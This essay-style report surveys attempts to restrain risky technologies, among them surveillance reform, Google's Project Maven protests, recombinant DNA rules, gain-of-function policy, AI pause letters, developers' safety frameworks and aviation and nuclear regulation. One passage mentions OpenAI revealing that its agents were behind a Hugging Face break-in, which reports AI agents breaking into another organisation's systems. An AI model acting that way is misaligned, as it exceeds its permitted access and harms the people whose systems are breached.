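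There is still a serious argument that surveillance could contribute to a catastrophe. Church warned in 1975 that the NSA's technology could let a dictator impose "total tyranny", because any group that tried to resist would be within the government's reach. The economist Bryan Caplan developed the idea in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past dictatorships ended through revolts, coups, succession struggles and foreign pressure. Most of these require people to organise without the government finding out, and cheap automated surveillance could prevent that. If such a regime also had no foreign rivals, it might last indefinitely, and the loss to later generations would be enormous. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

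The need for staff used to limit mass surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio, the United States today would need about 1.9 million. AI could do much of the reading and listening that once required people, and the groups opposing Section 702's renewal also warn that AI makes analysing Americans' data cheaper.

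But information is not always enough to keep a dictatorship in power. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's dissidents, and the regime still fell after Moscow declined to rescue it and its own leaders hesitated to have protesters shot. Limiting surveillance could also raise the risk of a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if small groups could one day build weapons that kill millions, very intrusive surveillance might be the only way to stop them. So it is unclear how much the reforms reduced catastrophic risk, though they protected many people from ordinary abuses.

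### Google's Project Maven

Employees can disclose a project and refuse to work on it. Their refusal matters most when their skills are scarce, because the company then has to worry about losing and recruiting staff.

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. Reporters revealed the contract in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

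The concession cost Google little compared with its annual revenue of over $100 billion. An executive told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that it might grow to $250 million a year. Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and Anduril, a new weapons company, also won a Maven contract. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The employees had kept Google out of one project, but there is no sign that they slowed the military's adoption of AI.

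Later protests at Google were less successful. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its terms prevent the companies from withdrawing services because of a boycott. Hundreds of workers have protested, but Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people after sit-ins in 2024.

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the same uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI said that its Pentagon contract, which drew more people into the ChatGPT boycott, contained similar limits.

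### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

If the staff of one AI company refused to train its next model, a competitor could carry on, much as Palantir did with Maven. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from AI company employees, tried to address this problem. It says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

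The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim as a company, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He stresses that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

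That makes the letter very different from the Maven petition. Its signatories did not threaten to stop work, and some of them were in charge of that work. Senior support made the letter harder to dismiss, but it also means the letter did not test whether employees can make a frontier company do something it doesn't want to do.

The letter came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Sam Altman said afterwards that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, starting with independent evaluators inside the companies. Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Amodei cited the July break-in as a reason to act, and the break-in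 may well have prompted these statements even without the letter.

The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat an agreement to slow down as competitors illegally restricting output, so the government would probably have to take part or change the law. President Trump has refused to support pacing, and his September accord with the companies was voluntary. In late November OpenAI suggested that companies could base pacing on how well their models predict text during training (thezvi, in *AI #196*). No government has yet built the tools that the signatories asked for.

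Employees who disclose problems are also still at risk. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (Associated Press) reports that three OpenAI researchers said in October that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks protection for AI whistleblowers might win enough votes in the new Congress to override a veto, though he is more confident of support for export controls.

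### Forty-three contests over AI

Maven, Nimbus and San Francisco's ban are among the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied. They searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", added cases from two earlier studies and from the news, and reduced 87 candidates to 43. Each case had to involve an identifiable group making specific demands of an identifiable institution. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer produced new categories.

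A case can have several of these outcomes:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Institution withdrew the system | 16 |
| Change in law, policy or wider practice | 15 |
| Compensation | 6 |
| Reversal of the harm to individuals | 5 |
| Repair of the system | 5 |
| Symbolic response or none | 6 |
| Still unresolved, at least in part | 16 |

Of the 27 disputes that had finished, 23 produced some real change. This share is far too high to be a general success rate, because one of the earlier studies looked at institutions that had decided to discontinue an algorithm. Even in this sample, surveillance was harder to stop. Institutions withdrew the system in two of the ten surveillance and biometrics cases, compared with eight of the fifteen cases about bias and the allocation of things like benefits and grades.

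Institutions usually resisted before they gave way. Most often, in 20 cases, they defended the system as accurate, efficient or good for the public. In 16 they avoided scrutiny, for instance by calling a formula a trade secret. They denied or played down the harm in 15 cases and denied responsibility in 15, with some overlap. Air Canada, for example, claimed its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In nine cases they tried to limit who could challenge them or where, and in five or six they made small concessions or stalled.

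Governments can delay the effects of a legal victory for so long that it achieves almost nothing. In Idaho, disabled people sued in 2012 over a formula that set their care budgets. The state agreed to replace it in 2017, and in 2025 a court held the state in contempt because it still had not finished. In 2023, Germany's constitutional court struck down the legal basis for a police data system in the state of Hesse. Hesse rewrote the law within months, and campaigners had to file a new complaint.

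The outcome counts don't fully capture such reversals. Pi and colleagues count Maven as both a withdrawal and a wider reform, and treat it as settled in 2018, so their coding leaves out Palantir's takeover of the project and the end of Google's weapons pledge.

Pi and colleagues find that institutions gave way fastest when the harm had already happened, people could trace it to a particular decision, and an alternative was easy to adopt. When an algorithm downgraded nearly 40% of A-level results in Britain in 2020, the government went back to teachers' grades within days. Campaigns against future harms did worse, especially when the demand threatened something central to the institution. Only two of the 43 cases were attempts to halt the development of more powerful AI: a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month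 pause. Neither won a pause. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners in this position should first gather evidence and secure procedural safeguards, which is closer to what the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories requested than to what either campaign did.

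## Restricting research before a technology is deployed

Pi and colleagues found that campaigns against future harms did worse than campaigns against harms that had already happened. But a technology is usually easiest to stop before anyone depends on it, when it has few investors, no customers, and no farmers or factory workers who would lose their living to a ban. Maas suggests in his Verfassungsblog essay that past restraint was easier when a technology needed long development and had no profitable uses along the way.

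Restricting research before a technology is deployed is difficult because nobody can yet prove the danger, and the experiments that would settle the question may be the ones people want to stop. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't foresee a technology's harms while it is young enough to change easily, and by the time they can, changing it is slow and expensive.

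Researchers can agree to hold off on experiments, funders can attach conditions to their grants, and whoever controls a site can refuse to allow an experiment there. In the 1970s, American scientists and officials used all three methods to restrict research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms.

### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, because he was worried about an experiment Berg was planning. Berg intended to put DNA from a virus that might cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dismissed the worry at first but abandoned the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

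By 1973 other scientists had used the new methods to make *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one gave bacteria a resistance that their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many scientists protested but everyone observed the moratorium.

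In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most agreed that the research should resume under strict rules, though some openly dissented. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this work in the United States, issued guidelines based on their recommendations in June 1976.

The guidelines required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary laboratory practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). There were also three levels of biological containment. At the middle level, scientists had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one in 100 million bacteria would survive outside the laboratory.

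Scientists who broke the rules risked their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, and the NIH penalised him for three years. Companies had no grants to lose, but some, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, voluntarily submitted their plans for review. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, recounts both episodes in the foreword to Fredrickson's *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001), a memoir by the NIH's director at the time.

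The feared accidents from recombinant DNA research never happened. The NIH relaxed its guidelines rapidly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Paul Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

The moratorium therefore probably didn't prevent a disaster. It was still sensible, because in 1974 nobody could rule out an epidemic, and Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most. But Fredrickson thought the Asilomar rules limited experiments so severely that they made it harder to find out how large the risk was. The 1976 guidelines also had no clear procedure for revising them, and by 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of Asilomar's organisers, was worried that the NIH was relaxing them too slowly.

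### The Cambridge city council

Harvard's plan for a special recombinant DNA laboratory alarmed some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held a heated, televised meeting about a total ban on the same day that the NIH issued its guidelines (Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels (Science for the People's *Current Opinion*). It later extended the moratorium by several months.

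The council also appointed a review board of local residents. According to Cambridge Day, they included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they recommended letting the research continue under rules adapted from the NIH's. The council unanimously made those rules law in February 1977. Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, supported the law, The Harvard Crimson reported.

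The residents on the board reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, so the Cambridge City Council's intervention probably changed little about how researchers worked. But the council's ordinance applied to any institution using recombinant DNA in the city, including companies without NIH funding. The board is also good evidence that people without scientific training can judge a technical dispute if they have a few months to study it.

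### What Asilomar left out

Critics of Asilomar think the scientists acted partly to keep control of their own field. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, quote David Baltimore, an organiser, describing the meeting beforehand as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Berg confirms that the scientists avoided restrictive national legislation, though he counts this as a success. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists as publicly declaring restraint before anyone could impose it on them.

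The critics also object to Asilomar's narrow agenda. Before the conference, much of the debate was about whether people should alter human genes. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how attention then moved to laboratory accidents and to who should regulate the research. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the meeting considered "the means, not the ends". Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, had no representative there. One of its members, Jonathan King, said inviting a single left-winger to a conference of 150 people would have been "a set-up".

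For catastrophic risk, the most important omission at Asilomar was weapons. Baltimore told the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then said the meeting would not deal with the subject. One working group wanted to call for a treaty against genetically altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left this out. The meeting instead adopted a vaguer sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. A statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped it, since even the Biological Weapons Convention didn't, but it might have alerted other governments to the danger.

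Berg replied that a three-day meeting had to focus on experiments scientists were about to do, and that the other problems lay far in the future. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out gene therapy, which doctors could not yet perform. It is a much weaker defence of leaving out weapons, because Baltimore and others already considered that threat serious.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. That is plausible, though the effect is hard to separate from everything else that has affected trust in science since 1975. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, which involve more money and deeper ethical disagreement.

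### Dangerous pathogens

H5N1 bird flu had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two teams of scientists reported that they had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. A US advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out some details, then reversed itself and supported full publication, with a vote of 12 to 6 on one of the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces what followed.

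In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year and ended it once the NIH had drafted rules for funding the research. The pause was easy to agree on because the signatories expected to resume the research, and they used the time to defend it.

In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories involving live anthrax, forgotten smallpox samples and H5N1, the US government paused funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Funding for approved projects resumed in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a special review. Researchers had to show that the pathogen could credibly cause a future pandemic, that there was no equally good but safer way to answer their question,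 and that the benefits justified the risk. Epstein considers the requirement for a credible threat the most important. A pathogen that would never arise outside a laboratory could start a pandemic only if researchers made it.

Francis Collins, then NIH director, told The New York Times in 2017 how many projects the pause had affected. The counts for the HHS review come from Epstein.

| Restriction | Projects affected |
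|---|---|
| Researchers' voluntary pause, 2012–13 | No count available |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | 21 halted at first, of which 10 later received exemptions |
| HHS review, 2017–24 | 4 reviewed: 2 approved with changes, 1 funded without its riskiest part, 1 rejected |

HHS reviewed only four projects in seven years, which is surprisingly few given that 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the official definition. If not, most of the research was escaping review.

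A project could also escape the rules because the agency funding it decided whether they applied. The NIH funded experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. The agency decided that neither the pause nor the later review covered the experiments, but told the laboratory to stop and report back if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH says these viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it. There is still no definitive evidence of where that virus came from.

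Nobody knows how much danger the restrictions prevented, because experts disagree enormously about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such research in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, calculated that an accident in his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Halting a few projects could save more lives than many much larger campaigns if the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is even roughly right, whereas Fouchier's estimate would mean that the restrictions only delayed useful research.

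### The 2025 order and private research

A broader US policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump cancelled it in an executive order that also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning certain experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. He gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, according to *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*. Researchers and the NIH reportedly struggled to apply the order's criteria consistently (*Discerning dangerous gain of function*). In July 2025 the journal Science reported that the NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

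The replacement policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to an independent body for review, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Violators can lose access to federal funding for up to five years. Agencies had until November 2026 to explain how they would apply it, so there is little evidence yet of how it works in practice.

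All these American rules apply only to institutions that receive federal money. The new policy also makes these institutions monitor some of their privately funded research. Epstein points out that covering companies that take no federal money would require new regulations or a new law.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA could close part of this gap by checking what their customers order, regardless of who funds the research. The 2025 order called for a plan by that November to extend such checks beyond federally funded research. The plan had not appeared by June 2026, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

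### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each main building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that people's immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread among people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists recommended that nobody make one and that funders not support attempts to do so.

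The scientists who warned against building mirror bacteria thought that making one was at least a decade away. Some had been working towards it, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. The loss to research was limited because they did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and at a conference that February for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. Stevens and Newman complained that the anniversary organisers gave more thought to how mirror-life research might proceed than to whether to stop it. But the US government has since taken the stricter position. A footnote in its July 2026 policy lists creating mirror organisms among the research it will not fund, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

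The warning became a condition of American funding in less than two years, without protests or an accident. This early restraint is encouraging, but it was easy because nobody was close to building a mirror bacterium or making money from one. It will be harder to maintain once a laboratory could succeed in a year or two, especially one with private funding or in a country without such a rule.

### Solar geoengineering

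Opponents of solar geoengineering have also acted early. SPICE, a British project, planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground, to test equipment that might one day spray reflective particles. Its organisers announced the test in mid-September 2011 and postponed it on 26 September, partly because they expected opposition. Later that day the campaign organisation ETC Group published an open letter against the test, and more than 50 groups eventually signed it. The letter therefore can't have caused the postponement, though it may have contributed to the test's cancellation in April 2012. Harrison attributes the cancellation more to the team's conflict of interest over a patent.

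Refusing researchers a site can be more direct. Harvard's SCoPEx team needed the Swedish Space Corporation to launch its balloon, and the company withdrew after the letter from the Saami Council and environmental groups. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That June, the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously refused to let University of Washington researchers continue a study of cloud brightening in which they sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier. The city's consultants had found no significant health risk.

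Others went ahead. After Make Sunsets released sulphur in Mexico, the Mexican government announced a ban and the company moved its flights to the United States. Stardust, an American-Israeli company, is a more serious competitor to the universities. It raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles and a way to spray them, compared with the $750,000 that Make Sunsets had received by 2023. The British government's research agency ARIA also began funding outdoor experiments in 2025.

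Opposition has therefore done more to delay academic tests than to stop the field. If university scientists withdraw and a company continues, outsiders may learn less about the risks, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their results secret. Harrison thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested heavily. By that reasoning, the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when, he says, universities dominated the research.

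### The AI pause letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no pause followed. Elon Musk also signed, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

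The scientists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA were giving up their own experiments, while most signatories of the 2023 letter on AI were asking others to stop. AI was also no longer at an early stage by then. ChatGPT had around 100 million users, and Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI.

The institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which nobody had yet built, until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people signed. The demand resembles the one about mirror bacteria, but it is much harder to carry out. Biologists can make mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium, whereas AI companies earn money from each more capable model and nobody agrees on which model would be the last safe one.

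### Developers' safety frameworks

AI companies have tried to set such limits themselves. In a threshold commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer might have to protect the model from theft and block dangerous requests. A developer that can't do this in time should stop training the model or delay its release. Anthropic based its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

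A threshold commitment lets a company continue until there is evidence of danger, which avoids part of Collingridge's dilemma. But it works only if the tests detect the danger and the company keeps its promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

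These standards are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a company that combined the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so most could do much better without inventing new ones. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

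Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, made an unusually firm promise to pause training if the company's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on public reports about the risks and a published plan for improving safety.

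Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were racing ahead. Critics took the change as a sign that companies will drop voluntary promises when they become burdensome. Transformer titled its article about the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

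Anthropic's argument that competitors would take its place if it stopped may well be correct. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and could have foreseen this problem when it made the promise. It paused some training after incidents later in 2026, but its policy no longer requires it to stop when the race is close, which is when a developer has the strongest reason to neglect safety.

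## Licensing, inspection and learning from accidents

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody could enforce it. Airlines and reactor owners, by contrast, need a government's permission to operate, and the government can withdraw it.

Regulators of dangerous machines usually work in a loop. A company must show that its design is safe enough before putting it into use, and must then report accidents and serious faults. Independent investigators work out what went wrong, and the regulator uses their findings to change the rules for every company, including those that have not had an accident.

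### How flying became safer

Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, is most dangerous to aircraft near the ground. Between 1964 and 1985, it caused or contributed to 26 major airline accidents in the United States that killed 620 people. The last was the crash of a Delta flight at Dallas in August 1985. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, blamed the crash partly on a lack of training and of equipment to detect wind shear. In 1988 the Federal Aviation Administration, which makes the rules, ordered airlines to install warning systems and train their pilots. Since the mid-1990s such accidents have happened about once a decade.

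Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has measured the overall trend for decades. MIT News' *Study* gives his figures for the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
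| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019. About 13,000 of them would have died at the fatality rate of the 1970s, compared with about 330 at the rate of 2018–2022.

Barnett measured the fall but did not test its causes. He suggests that better technology, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and NTSB all contributed. In 2018–2022, passengers in the group of countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so aircraft design probably explains little of the gap. Training, maintenance, air traffic control and inspection are more likely causes, though a poor country might struggle to pay for these even with an excellent regulator.

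### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two of the worst crashes in that last period, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people in total. They count against the group with the worst records, although the fatal flaw was in an American aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. Its new software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification. These employees know the aircraft best, but they depend on the manufacturer for their jobs. Late in the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing made its MCAS flight-control software much more powerful. The company admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements about this change. A congressional inquiry in 2020 also blamed the FAA for grossly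 insufficient oversight and found that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

The FAA had a chance to learn from the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash followed three months later. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and created penalties for companies that pressure them.

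The reform did not fix everything. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the NTSB faulted both Boeing's management of its factory and the FAA's oversight. Still, nobody died, and the FAA capped Boeing's production until the company could show better quality control.

### Three Mile Island

The most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant began on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The reactor building kept nearly all the radioactive material from escaping.

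Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor survived because it was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that the mistake could uncover a core, but nobody passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

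President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the main problem was people rather than equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concentrated on licensing plants and on dramatic failures such as a burst in a large pipe, and had paid too little attention to how operators would handle a series of small faults. The NRC responded with new rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans, and stationed more inspectors at the plants full time.

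The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from rival utilities, visit each plant and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the utilities' chief executives as a group, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Utilities accepted this because they expected that another accident at any plant would threaten them all. Protest had made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it was the accident that led utilities to change how they ran them.

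INPO's figures start in 1980, when few of these reforms had taken effect. That year, American reactors shut down automatically about seven times for every 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year's running. By the mid-1990s, the rate had fallen below two. The NRC also counted "significant events", meaning faults with serious implications for safety, which fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is off, so the improvement can't all be credited to regulation and INPO.

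It is harder to say how much the chance of a meltdown fell. In 1982 a study for the NRC used reports of faults from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that American reactors would have between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 years of operation. INPO replied that this was about thirty times too high. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At the NRC study's rate, they would have had 8 to 20 severe accidents in that time, but they have had none. If INPO was right, we would have expected less than one accident even without the reforms. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the reforms achieved.

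There was at least one close call. In 2002, workers inspecting the Davis-Besse reactor found that acid had eaten through its steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection, and INPO had missed the problem on its visits.

### Fukushima

Japan had licences, inspectors and safety rules when a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima in March 2011. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than a thousand people. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

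The commission described this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its power. In the early 1990s, another Japanese safety body considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure, and it asked the operators to draft the explanation of why such preparation was unnecessary.

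TEPCO's own decisions, as well as weak rules, left its reactors exposed. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, well above the ground on which the reactors stood, but managers delayed acting on the finding. Another utility under the same regulator had built its Onagawa plant on higher ground, and that plant survived the 2011 tsunami.

In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a more independent one, which required reactors to meet stricter standards before they could restart. Only 14 of Japan's 54 reactors had restarted by the end of 2025. That reduced the risk from reactors, but Japan burned more coal and gas in the meantime, with harmful effects like those of Germany's phase-out.

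### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A disaster can also get a law passed. In 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to lower drug prices and make companies prove that their drugs worked. By mid-1962 his opponents had stripped out most of it. That July, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a strengthened bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

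The new law was a poor match for the disaster. Thalidomide was unsafe, and Kelsey had blocked it under a 1938 law that already required evidence of safety. That earlier law had followed a medicine that killed about a hundred people. The 1962 law mainly added a requirement to prove effectiveness, because this was already in Kefauver's bill. His measures on prices and patents did not survive. Legislators who want to act quickly after a disaster tend to pass something close to a bill they are already considering.

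### When the first accident could be the last

Regulators learn from accidents that society survives. Thousands of passengers died before flying became as safe as it is, but each crash killed at most a few hundred, and the rest of the world could change the rules. If a technology's first serious accident could kill 100 million people, waiting for it would be an appalling way to find out which rules were needed, and a disaster that destroyed a civilisation might leave no regulator to write them.

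Regulators can require a developer to make a safety case before anything goes wrong. A safety case explains why a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start writing the case when development begins, which makes them think about possible accidents while they can still change the design. They revise it until they retire the system.

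Companies can also write safety cases as a formality, which engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a British military Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod's long record meant it was safe.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk the same mistake. The safety cases proposed for AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of their evidence. A safety case for release would also barely cover accidents that happen inside the company beforehand.

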